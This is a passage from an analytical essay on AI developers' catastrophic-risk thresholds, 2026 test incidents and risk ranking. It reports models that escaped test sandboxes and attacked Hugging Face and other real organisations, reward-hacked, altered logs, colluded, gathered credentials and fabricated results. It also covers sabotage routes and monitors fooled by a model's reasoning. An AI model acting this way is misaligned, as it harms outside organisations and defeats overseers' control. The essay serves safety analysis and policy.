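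Even the stronger promise does not address leaders' reliance on AI advice. A president with ten minutes to decide could approve a model's recommendation and still have formal control of the decision. The channel for incidents may be more useful, because one government could use it to tell the other that a malfunction or hackers caused an alarming event.

### Attacks on command systems

False warnings of nuclear attack have happened without AI or hackers. In 1979, American warning screens showed a large Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be false. Both cases ended safely because people doubted the warning and had time to look for other evidence. An attacker who could falsify several sources at once would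 make a false warning harder to doubt.

There is little public evidence on whether AI could help anyone hack nuclear weapons systems, since governments keep these systems secret and are unlikely to publish tests of their weaknesses. OpenAI's Astra model can break into well-protected software, but a military network that is separate from the internet presents different problems. That ability is still worryingly close to what an attack on such a network would require, and it is improving quickly.

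The safeguards that stop a model from attacking a bank would also help stop it from attacking a nuclear warning system, so this danger doesn't need its own nuclear threshold. OpenAI's cyber threshold covers it reasonably well, but Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, which leaves a gap here as elsewhere.

### Whether a nuclear war could end humanity

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examined whether AI could help cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate damage to the climate (The Sociable, 2025). RAND found that AI was unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, but could do enormous damage if somebody designed it to and gave it access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

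RAND considered nuclear war unlikely to cause human extinction and pandemics a greater threat, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*. People live in too many places for explosions to kill everyone directly. The larger worry is nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. RAND thought some people would probably survive that too.

That conclusion is a poor reason to leave nuclear war off a list of catastrophes. A war that killed a hundred million people would exceed OpenAI's threshold tens of thousands of times over, and would meet Anthropic's test of destabilising global systems. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, who led the RAND study, calls pandemics and nuclear war "real, tangible concerns, more so than AI doom".

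### Where the evidence points

The best-supported way AI could contribute to a nuclear disaster is by giving bad advice to a government that already has nuclear weapons. This requires no fissile material or break-in. Payne notes that armed forces already use AI for intelligence analysis and decision support, and both war-game studies found that some models will recommend nuclear strikes under some conditions. The evidence is still weak, because nobody has shown that such advice would change what a real leader does. But help with building a bomb, which developers focus on most in their lists, faces physical obstacles that better models won't remove.

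Developers understandably concentrate on weapon-building, because they can filter what a member of the public asks a chatbot but have much less say over how a president uses advice. In early 2024, Rivera and colleagues noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all banned military uses of their models. But by August 2025, Axios reported, Anthropic had been working with the NNSA for more than a year on how to use Claude safely in top-secret settings. A company that supplies a model to a government has some influence over the terms. Before it supplies one for use in a crisis, it should test whether the model recommends escalation, including under a deadline, and show the results to the officials who will rely on it.

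## Loss of control and automated AI research

Between July and September 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission during tests. The damage was small, and the models seem to have been trying to finish their tests. Loss of control, the category in which the AI system itself is the danger, had been one of the more speculative on developers' lists, and the incidents made it much less so. A related category, automated AI research, covers the danger that progress becomes too fast for safeguards to keep up.

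### From a bad habit to lasting harm

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The score only approximates what the developer wants, so a model that can pass a coding test by tampering with it may learn to do so. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

Training could give a model a goal its developer never intended, which the model may hide to avoid correction. It could also make a model reckless, so that it pursues only its assigned task but disregards the harm this causes.

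Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment on how such habits form. The company trained a model on 80 practice tasks that models had cheated on, or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems, tampered with its own scoring and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models did anything as severe. So rewarding a model for cheating can make it misbehave far more broadly, though Anthropic doesn't think cheating is the only cause.

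A reckless model can do far more harm than it could in a chat window if a company gives it passwords, lets it change code, and leaves it to work for hours while nobody reads most of what it does. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that a persistent model has more chances to take unwanted actions. When OpenAI tried such a model internally, it saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed, and it paused access.

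The harm lasts only if the model damages something that people can't easily repair. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report considers eight ways a model could do this. It could hold back effort on safety research or falsify it, hide weaknesses in code for later models to use, or corrupt the data that trains them. It could copy itself out of the company, or keep running inside it unnoticed. It could also interfere with other AI developers or with governments. OpenAI and Anthropic both once treated copying as a leading danger, but it is now only one of several routes.

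Suppose a model working on safety research alters some results so that its successor looks safer than it is. The company relies on those results, gives the successor more access and has it help train the next model. By the time someone doubts the original results, the company may not know which later evidence to trust.

Anthropic expects to catch most attempts at sabotage inside the company because a model would probably have to try more than once. If monitoring had an independent 50 per cent chance of catching each attempt, it would have a 99.9 per cent chance of catching at least one of ten. But a monitor that misses one attempt may miss the next for the same reason, and a model might wait and make only one attempt. The argument is therefore less reassuring about models that hide a wrong goal than about reckless ones.

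### How faster research raises other risks

AI systems already help the companies that build them write code and run experiments. If they could do most of that research themselves, each model could speed up work on a better one, which could then speed up the work further. Anthropic warns that this could make every other threat in its policy develop very quickly.

If automated research sped up AI progress, developers would have less time to prepare safeguards. Anthropic, for example, had about 11 months to test and improve its biological filters before it judged that a model had probably crossed its threshold for helping novices with biological weapons. If AI had progressed twice as fast, the company would have had less than six months.

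Automation would speed up some defences too. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. But hospitals would still need time to update their equipment and legislatures to write laws, so safety might not improve as fast as the models do.

Fast progress could also upset the balance of power between countries, which is one reason Anthropic's threshold covers research on energy, robotics and weapons as well as AI. And it would make loss of control harder to detect. At that stage, Anthropic notes, AI systems might do much of the analysis behind a company's risk assessments, so a misaligned model could manipulate the evidence about itself. (A *misaligned* model is one whose behaviour departs from what its developer intended.)

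### Thresholds for losing control

Anthropic's threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. People must rely on the model heavily, and it must have extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate ability to pursue goals and deceive. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the model could commit sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. The same model might therefore cross the threshold inside an AI company but not in a cooking app.

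OpenAI's framework for regulators has three tiers, which concern only ability:

- **Tier 1.** The model reliably completes complex tasks but falls short of human experts. It deceives people only in narrow situations, with heavy prompting.
- **Tier 2.** The model roughly matches an expert on long, complex work. It can reliably escape detection in many kinds of test, even when monitors read its *chain of thought*, the working notes it writes before acting.
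- **Tier 3.** The model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods. Monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control.

OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory. One weakness is that they tie skill to stealth, so a highly skilled model that makes no effort to hide wouldn't clearly fit tier 2 or tier 3, even though it could do serious damage if nobody is watching.

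In the September 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind was concerned about a model that understands its situation and can get around oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, the company couldn't rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

### Thresholds for automated research

The companies' thresholds for automated AI research are more concrete, but they describe very different amounts of automation.

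| Developer and level | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, "high" | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, "critical" | The model is a better research scientist than any human, or AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months |
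| Anthropic | Models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate, or a model could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |

OpenAI's "high" level would come first, since a model needs less capability to be a good assistant to each researcher than to replace them all. Once a model reaches that level, OpenAI must strengthen its security. Anthropic has no equivalent early threshold, though it says in its policy that one might be sensible.

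Under Anthropic's test, progress has doubled only if its pace is twice what the company would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. It must be plausible that automation, and not just more staff or computing power, caused much of the increase. Progress must also seem likely to accelerate further if the trend continues.

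Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two normal years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power, and better methods make each unit of that power three times as useful. Together they have the effect of 3 × 3 = 9 times as much computing power. Two normal years bring 9 × 9 = 81 times as much, so doubled progress requires a gain of about 81 times in one year, rather than 2 × 9 = 18.

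Computing power may not grow faster even if AI does the research, because people still have to build the chips and data centres. Extending Anthropic's example shows how much harder the threshold would then be to reach.

| One year of progress | Computing power | Efficiency | Combined gain | Speed compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3× | 3× | 9× | 1 |
| Two years of efficiency gains in one | 3× | 9× | 27× | 1.5 |
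| Three years of efficiency gains in one | 3× | 27× | 81× | 2 |

If computing power still tripled, researchers would have to fit three years of efficiency gains into one to reach the threshold. A company could improve its methods twice as fast and still fall short. Doubling each researcher's productivity might speed up progress even less, because researchers would still have to wait for computers to finish their experiments.

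### Why Anthropic keeps revising the test

In October 2024, a model could cross Anthropic's threshold either by doing all the work of one entry-level remote researcher or by dramatically speeding up progress. The company split these into two thresholds in March 2025. Its current policy combines them again, but the model now has to be able to replace the whole research staff. In July 2026, Anthropic decided that a gain from AI doesn't count if other obstacles cancel it out.

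The company keeps revising the test because it wants to detect a change in the pace of research, which no single measurement captures. A model that can do a junior researcher's work may not speed up the company's research much if senior staff still have to choose the experiments and check the results. Measuring overall progress avoids that problem, but progress also depends on money, chips and luck.

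A more critical reading is that these changes, even if each made sense, together delayed the point at which the company would have to act. As models improved, the first half of the test went from replacing one junior employee to replacing everyone.

The evidence that models remain below the threshold has also been weak. METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that rated the danger from automated research as very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was too small, with questions too coarse, to reveal much. The company had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the rating based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the rating because of its own tests, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in an important field.

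METR also objected that Anthropic's argument did not account for large gains in speed before full automation. This is a good reason to add an earlier threshold like OpenAI's "high". Anthropic reported in August that its models' abilities were growing at an increasing rate, but not yet twice as fast as before AI began to help. With an earlier threshold, the public would know what the company will do in the meantime.

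### The test incidents of 2026

In May 2026, METR had already published a study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Some agents had made up results or tried to hide what they had done.

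On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of an isolated test of their hacking skills. They had entered Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four patterns behind this behaviour:

- reward hacking
- persistence on tasks that seemed impossible
- unauthorised communication between agents that should have worked separately
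- agents adopting one another's goals

The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Many agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly expected the grader to reject it, so they continued for days without improving their scores. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that some also tried to tamper with logs as part of their efforts to fool the scorer.

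OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. It found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, and later a fourth from January, in which Claude had attacked real organisations. In each case, Anthropic had asked Claude to break into a fictional target and wrongly told it that it had no internet access. Anthropic then found nothing else as serious in a wider search of about 481 million records.

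In early August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in one of its tests. Meta disclosed the same month that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system, and blamed an error by an independent testing company (Rep. Lieu's office, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). Google's models were also involved in such incidents (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

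### The case that these were security errors

The sceptics' best argument is that the companies ran powerful hacking tools in badly secured laboratories. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar calls OpenAI's incident "more of a containment story than an attacker story". He thinks the outcome of such incidents still depends on basic cybersecurity. The models were taking part in hacking exercises without the safeguards used in public versions. If the laboratories had isolated them properly, no outsiders would have been harmed.

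Anthropic initially took much the same view. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the company's incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had apparently mistaken the real systems for part of the simulation. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that its most recent model stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was real.

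By 9 September, Anthropic had withdrawn that interpretation, because its first review had relied too much on what the models said they believed. It re-ran the incidents from various points and changed the evidence the models saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but had little effect on its actions. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The model that had stopped by itself in July continued its attack in most of the re-runs, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

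Anthropic now blames two faults in the models, recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time, but always after correctly stating that they were in a simulation.

The British test is the hardest case for the sceptics to explain. The testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so it had nothing to escape from, and it still took actions that nobody had authorised. Better isolation would have prevented the other incidents, as Anthropic agrees, but companies can't rely on it once they put such a model to work, because a useful AI agent often needs internet access.

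Biased reasoning can also defeat a safeguard. Anthropic checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. One type, which reads a model's chain of thought after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led it to classify the situation as unreal. The company's live monitors reliably caught this behaviour. A monitor that judges a model's actions is therefore safer than one that accepts the model's explanation.

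### How close this came to loss of control

The incidents show that capable models will sometimes take serious, unauthorised action to complete a task. Some of OpenAI's agents noted that their actions were probably not allowed, and took them anyway. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the independent investigators, calls the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. OpenAI also uses the phrase "warning shot".

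The companies haven't shown that any model had a hidden long-term aim. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight in its four incidents. OpenAI's case is more worrying on the last two points, since its agents worked together and some tried to alter logs. Some agents also stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. This resembles the classic fear that an AI system with almost any goal will find it useful to gain power. But the agents were trying to beat a test, and OpenAI doesn't report that they had plans beyond it.

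Finding no evidence of a hidden aim is only mildly reassuring, because a model that could hide its aims well would leave few signs of them, and Anthropic has learned not to simply trust a model's account of itself. But researchers found plenty of evidence of recklessness in the same records, so recklessness is the better explanation for what happened.

The incidents also fell far short of a catastrophe. The OpenAI agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI says none of its own customer data was affected. Anthropic says that in the most serious of its first three incidents, Claude got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. That is far below even California's threshold for a catastrophe. For incidents like these to become catastrophic, a model would need a more dangerous target, more time before anyone noticed, or a reason to continue after the test.

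### The pauses and the delay

OpenAI paused training for two weeks in August, the first time it had paused part of its AI development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, but that the incident had shown how urgent they were.

The second pause was broader. On 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models and stopped using them with tools. An agent in a training run had bypassed the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Work resumed on 1 October. Later that month, OpenAI said its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access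 for frontier model training*, 2026).

In August, Anthropic said that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its own higher-risk training for several weeks. It had also frozen changes to its training tasks for about a month in the spring, and found problems in more than 10 per cent of the tasks.

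On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to the company's latest model. He said that without stronger safeguards the model was more likely to help criminals or to take unauthorised actions such as hacking. He added that the delay could last longer if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic also limited its employees' use of the model. Johnson reports that the company will also try waiting two weeks before it uses a frontier model to help train later ones. The wait is short, but it directly slows the cycle in which AI builds better AI.

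Neither company's control thresholds required these steps. The companies took them because something had gone wrong or they feared it would. That suggests good judgement in 2026, but a company under more commercial pressure could decide differently.

A trigger based on incidents would be easier to apply than the existing tiers, because nobody would need to measure a model's stealth or guess at its goals. Developers could promise that if a model enters an outside system without permission, they will stop similar runs until they understand the cause and have fixed it. OpenAI did something close to this in September. Such a rule would cover the kind of failure that has already happened, but it wouldn't catch a model that hides its actions well, so developers would still need tests for deception.

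## How the categories are ranked against one another

Developers rarely rank the catastrophic risks on their published lists, so outsiders have to infer a ranking by looking at which risks can stop a release and which have working safeguards. Anthropic also rates its categories, but in words such as "low" and "very low", not numbers. Researchers have tried to supply numbers, but these depend heavily on uncertain probabilities. In one set of estimates, the AI-related risk of an engineered epidemic could be about as costly as AI-linked fraud or a hundred times more costly.

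### Signs of priority

Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement come first at OpenAI because they can delay a release. Nuclear weapons and autonomous replication come lower because OpenAI only studies them. Manipulation is probably lower still, since it appears only in the document OpenAI writes for regulators.

The safeguards against biological weapons are the most thoroughly tested. Anthropic pays outsiders to attack its filters. It also regularly sends identical test prompts to its own service and to the Amazon and Google clouds that host its models, to check that the filters block the same content everywhere. These checks evidently missed the contractor platforms, where the filters were off at the time.

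Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattack, but it treats the danger as a priority in some of its other work. For example, it tries to stop rivals from training models on Claude's answers. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company judges these defences by whether a model trained on those answers gets better at coding, biology or cyber-offence.

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that the stakes in automated research could be "a multiple" of those in any other category, because the balance of power in the world might change permanently. But it gave automated research the lowest risk rating of the four categories, because it thought its models were still far from being able to do the work.

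### Anthropic's ratings in February and August

The February ratings below come from Anthropic's own report. The August ratings come from two detailed reviews of the company's second report, one by Mowshowitz and the other titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by a model (in August, "misalignment in high-stakes settings") | Very low but not negligible | Low |
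| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence than before |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible (Anthropic later changed this to low) | Low but not negligible |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

These ratings measure the risk that remains after safeguards, so they don't show which danger gets the most attention. In February, known weapons had a lower rating than new ones, partly because Anthropic had spent months building filters against the known ones. For new weapons, the only current safeguard in the report's summary was continued testing of what models could do.

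Accounts of the August report differ on whether the rating for automated research changed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes it as staying at "low", but the February report's summary and conclusion both give "very low". Another passage in the February report calls the same risk "low for the time being", which may explain the confusion. By the formal ratings, three of the four risks rose.

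Anthropic raised the misalignment rating because of the incidents in cybersecurity tests, although it wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of very low. The company had given Claude access to internal messages and documents and asked it to review a draft of the report. According to The Next Web, Claude disclosed in its review that the decision to raise the rating was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides.

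Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* quotes Anthropic as saying that its most concrete tests for automated research "no longer capture increases" in what models can do. In a newer test, models try to find the causes of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally, found 62.8 per cent of the causes, compared with 54.8 per cent for Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85 per cent.

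### What "very low" means without a number

Anthropic has defined its terms for levels of risk mainly with other inexact words. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage used "very low but not negligible" to mean that its models did not pose a "significant risk" of actions that would contribute "significantly" to a later catastrophe.

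Anthropic also uses "low" as a general term that includes "very low". In its February report, it concluded that risks were "low" for all four threats, three of which it had just rated "very low". In April, it rated the alignment risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It then wrote in the safety document for its next major model, Mythos 5, that alignment risk "remains" low. It was therefore hard to tell how much Anthropic's view had changed when it raised the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" in its August report.

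Some of the evidence behind the ratings was also imprecise. For the February rating on automated research, Anthropic asked 16 staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was a chance of less than 50 per cent, so someone who put the chance at 40 per cent would have given the same answer as someone who put it at one in a thousand. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) recommends adding an option for less than 1 per cent. It also notes that five people first chose a higher answer, and that Anthropic went back to them to clarify what they meant.

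Anthropic rates both its marginal risk, meaning the risk its own models add, and the industry-wide risk. These can be very different. Suppose five companies offer equally dangerous models and the yearly chance of a disaster is 1 per cent. If one company withdrew its model, an attacker could use another, so each company adds almost no risk of its own. In February, Anthropic gave the same rating on both measures for automated research and both kinds of weapon.

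The August report did put numbers on new biological and chemical weapons. As Mowshowitz describes it, Anthropic estimated three probabilities:

- a 1 to 10 per cent chance that a given group or state tries to develop such a weapon
- a 1 to 10 per cent chance that an attempt succeeds
- a 5 to 20 per cent chance per decade that somebody then uses the weapon or lets it escape

Multiplying the low figures gives 1 in 200,000 for each potential attacker, and multiplying the high figures gives 1 in 500. With ten potential attackers, the range is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the totals Mowshowitz reports. The top of that range is 400 times the bottom, and the description "low, with substantial uncertainty" applies to all of it.

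Mowshowitz thinks several of the figures are too low, particularly the chance of an accidental release. He also points out that the steps affect one another. A state that expects to succeed is more likely to try, so if AI makes success easier, it also makes an attempt more likely. He thinks even a 2 per cent chance per decade makes this a very important risk to contain.

### Comparing an epidemic with fraud

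Expected harm, which is probability times size, can be used to compare a rare disaster with a steady loss such as fraud. If an epidemic that would kill 100,000 people has a 1 per cent chance each year, the expected harm is 1,000 deaths a year, even though in most years nobody would die.

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters about the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if language models had gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. By 2026, a model had scored more than twice as high as individual experts on a virology test.

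AI therefore adds 1.2 percentage points to the yearly risk. If the epidemic kills 100,000 people, that is 1,200 expected deaths a year. Comparing this with fraud requires a dollar value for the deaths. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, equates 12,000 deaths with about $100 billion, or roughly $8.3 million each. At that rate, the added risk costs $10 billion a year.

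The table compares this with the losses from internet crime that Americans reported in 2025, which were nearly $21 billion in all, including $893 million linked to AI. It shows the result for the experts' figure, for a tenth of it, and for ten times it.

| Yearly probability added by AI | Expected deaths a year | Value | Comparison with reported internet crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 points | 120 | $1 billion | About the same as AI-linked losses |
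| 1.2 points (median expert) | 1,200 | $10 billion | 11 times AI-linked losses, but half of all losses |
| 12 points | 12,000 | $100 billion | Nearly five times all losses |

A developer that used the experts' figure to rank dangers by expected harm would put the epidemic well ahead of AI-linked fraud. If that figure were slightly more than ten times too high, fraud would come first. The comparison is also rough because the fraud figures cover only one country and the epidemic figure leaves out illness and lost work.

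The assumed size of the epidemic matters just as much, because 100,000 deaths was the minimum in the survey question. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that AI could raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15 to 1 per cent, adding 12,000 deaths a year. This implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Combining that average with the experts' 1.2 points gives about 17,000 expected deaths a year, valued at about $140 billion. That is 14 times the result for epidemics of 100,000 deaths, though both assumptions about size are reasonable.

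Cyberattacks can also rank high by this measure. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* asked a small group of experts what would happen in 2026 if AI that could create worms became widely available. Their median estimate of the chance of an attack costing at least $10 billion roughly tripled, and expected damage from worms rose to two to five times its previous level, or tens of billions of dollars a year. The added damage could therefore exceed the $10 billion calculated for the epidemic, which strengthens the case for a cyber threshold at Anthropic.

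### How far forecasters disagree

Forecasters can disagree about the same risk by much more than a factor of ten. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* compares forecasts from a 2022 tournament in which specialists and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, estimated long-term risks to humanity. The median biorisk expert gave engineered pathogens a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 0.01 per cent.

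The experts and superforecasters agreed on some of the order. Both groups thought engineered pathogens were more likely than natural ones to cause extinction, but the experts thought they were 100 times as likely and the superforecasters only about six times. A survey can therefore give a fairly stable ranking without showing how much more money or effort the top risk deserves.

The experts' answers were also hard to reconcile. They predicted fewer biological attacks with at least 100,000 deaths, but a much higher chance of extinction, than the superforecasters did. Both views could be consistent if the experts expected a few attacks to be extraordinarily bad, but the combination suggests that people find it hard to give consistent answers about such rare events.

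Ranking the categories by survey is also difficult because few people know enough about all of them. A virologist may have little idea how likely a power grid is to fail. If specialists estimate only the risk they study, the ranking may partly reflect which field is most pessimistic. Asking the same people about every risk avoids this, but then most of them lack expertise on most of the questions.

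### Models that break a risk into parts

Analysts can estimate each step that leads to harm, rather than a single overall probability. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), written for the non-profit SaferAI, describes one way to do this. An analyst divides a scenario into factors and estimates what each would be without AI. Experts then judge how each factor would change, given a model's score on a particular test, and the analyst combines their answers to estimate the total harm.

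In an example with invented numbers, 50 criminal groups each attempt four attacks a year, one attempt in ten succeeds, and each success costs $5 million. That makes 20 successful attacks and $100 million in damage. If AI increases the number of groups, the attempts per group and the success rate by half each, these individually modest increases together more than triple the damage, to about $340 million.

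*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, using estimates from human experts and from AI systems that simulate experts. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends a related tool, the Bayesian network, which is a diagram of linked events in which the probability of each depends on the ones before it. If a new model passes a difficult hacking test, an analyst can enter the result and see how the chance of a serious attack changes.

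Both approaches let critics dispute a particular step instead of a vague overall rating. They work best for common cybercrime, because they can start from police and insurers' records of past attacks. Nobody has such records for engineered pandemics or for a model that sabotages its successor.

Even for cybercrime, the link between a test score and real attacks depends largely on expert judgement, and simulated experts add no new observations. Errors in the estimates can also multiply, so if each of six factors is estimated at twice its true value, the result is 64 times too high. Some errors will usually cancel out, but not if the experts all share the same mistaken view of how useful AI is to criminals.

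### Limits like those for aircraft and reactors

Regulators in some industries set the highest probability of disaster they will accept. Designers of large passenger aircraft must show that a catastrophic system failure is likely to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. American nuclear regulators use a benchmark of one accident that damages the reactor core per 10,000 years of operation. A rating of "low" for an AI risk combines how large the risk is with how much risk society will tolerate, and a similar limit for AI would separate the two.

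It is hard to show that a developer meets the limit. Engineers can run a valve thousands of times, count how often it sticks, and combine the results with those for a reactor's other parts. Safeguards against terrorists are harder to test this way because terrorists look for ways around them. A period without disasters is also weak evidence. A regulator relying on the record alone would need about 3,000 years without a disaster to be 95 per cent confident that the yearly risk is below 1 in 1,000.

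Anthropic's estimate of the annual risk from new weapons, for example, ranges from about 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500. If the law set a limit of 1 in 1,000, a regulator could not tell whether the company's risk was well below the limit or double it.

Limits would work better for parts of the system that a company can measure. Anthropic predicted that highly effective, publicly known jailbreaks for its biological filters would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. In February it reported that it knew of none in at least the previous six months, though it had taken longer than it hoped to fix the ones its testers found privately. A regulator could limit how many days such jailbreaks are available and how long fixes take. Meeting these limits would not prove that the risk of an epidemic was acceptable, but a regulator could tell when a company had missed them, whereas it is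 hard to show that a rating of "low" is wrong.

### Ranking by reversibility and lead time

Developers can also rank dangers by whether the harm is reversible and by lead time, the time needed to prepare a defence. If a defence takes 12 months to build and tests are likely to give three months' warning, the company must start nine months before it has clear evidence of the danger. If the defence takes two weeks, the company can wait for that evidence. Developers still have to estimate both periods, but they have more evidence for these estimates than for the probability of an unprecedented attack.

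Both main developers already use parts of this approach. OpenAI tracks only harms that are immediate or that nobody could remedy, and Anthropic emphasises prevention more when early warning is unlikely. They could apply it more systematically by publishing, for each category, how long the main defences would take and how much warning they expect.

Biological weapons would still rank near the top, because nobody can recall a virus and vaccines take months. Automated research would also rank near the top, because Anthropic fears it could lead to lasting changes in who holds power, and governments can take years to pass laws. Most fraud would rank lower, because investigators can shut down a scheme after it begins.

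The method still has to take some account of probability. Otherwise, any imaginable irreversible disaster would outrank a likely and damaging one. A developer would first need to set aside extremely unlikely scenarios, though a much rougher estimate would be enough for that than for a full ranking. The method would also rank large, reversible harms last however many people they affected, so it should guide only what a company prepares for early, not how it divides its whole safety budget.

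Cyberattack should rank close behind biological weapons, even if hospitals and factories could eventually repair most of the damage, because work on defences has to start early. OpenAI went from having no model at the "high" level for cybersecurity to having one at "critical" in less than nine months, and many hospitals and factories can't replace old equipment that quickly.

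## Objections to planning for speculative scenarios, and the replies

Some critics say that talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from the harm AI already does. Three survey experiments in 2024 found little sign of this. People who read alarming headlines worried more about catastrophe, but they still worried about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. The experiments did not test whether budgets and laws neglect present harms. Critics also object that warnings of dramatic risks benefit the companies that issue them, that the evidence is too weak to guide policy, and that developers' lists of risks leave out too much.

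### Distraction from present harms

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. The letter cited a paper on the dangers of language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, the four agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published on the website of DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, calls AI's harms "real and present" and traces them to the people and companies that deploy automated systems. The four wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and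 exploitative labour practices.

Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* brought the complaint to a wide scientific audience that year. The argument works even if catastrophe is possible. Parliaments have limited time and regulators have limited staff, so if hypothetical AI systems take up much of both, people whom AI has already harmed will wait longer for help.

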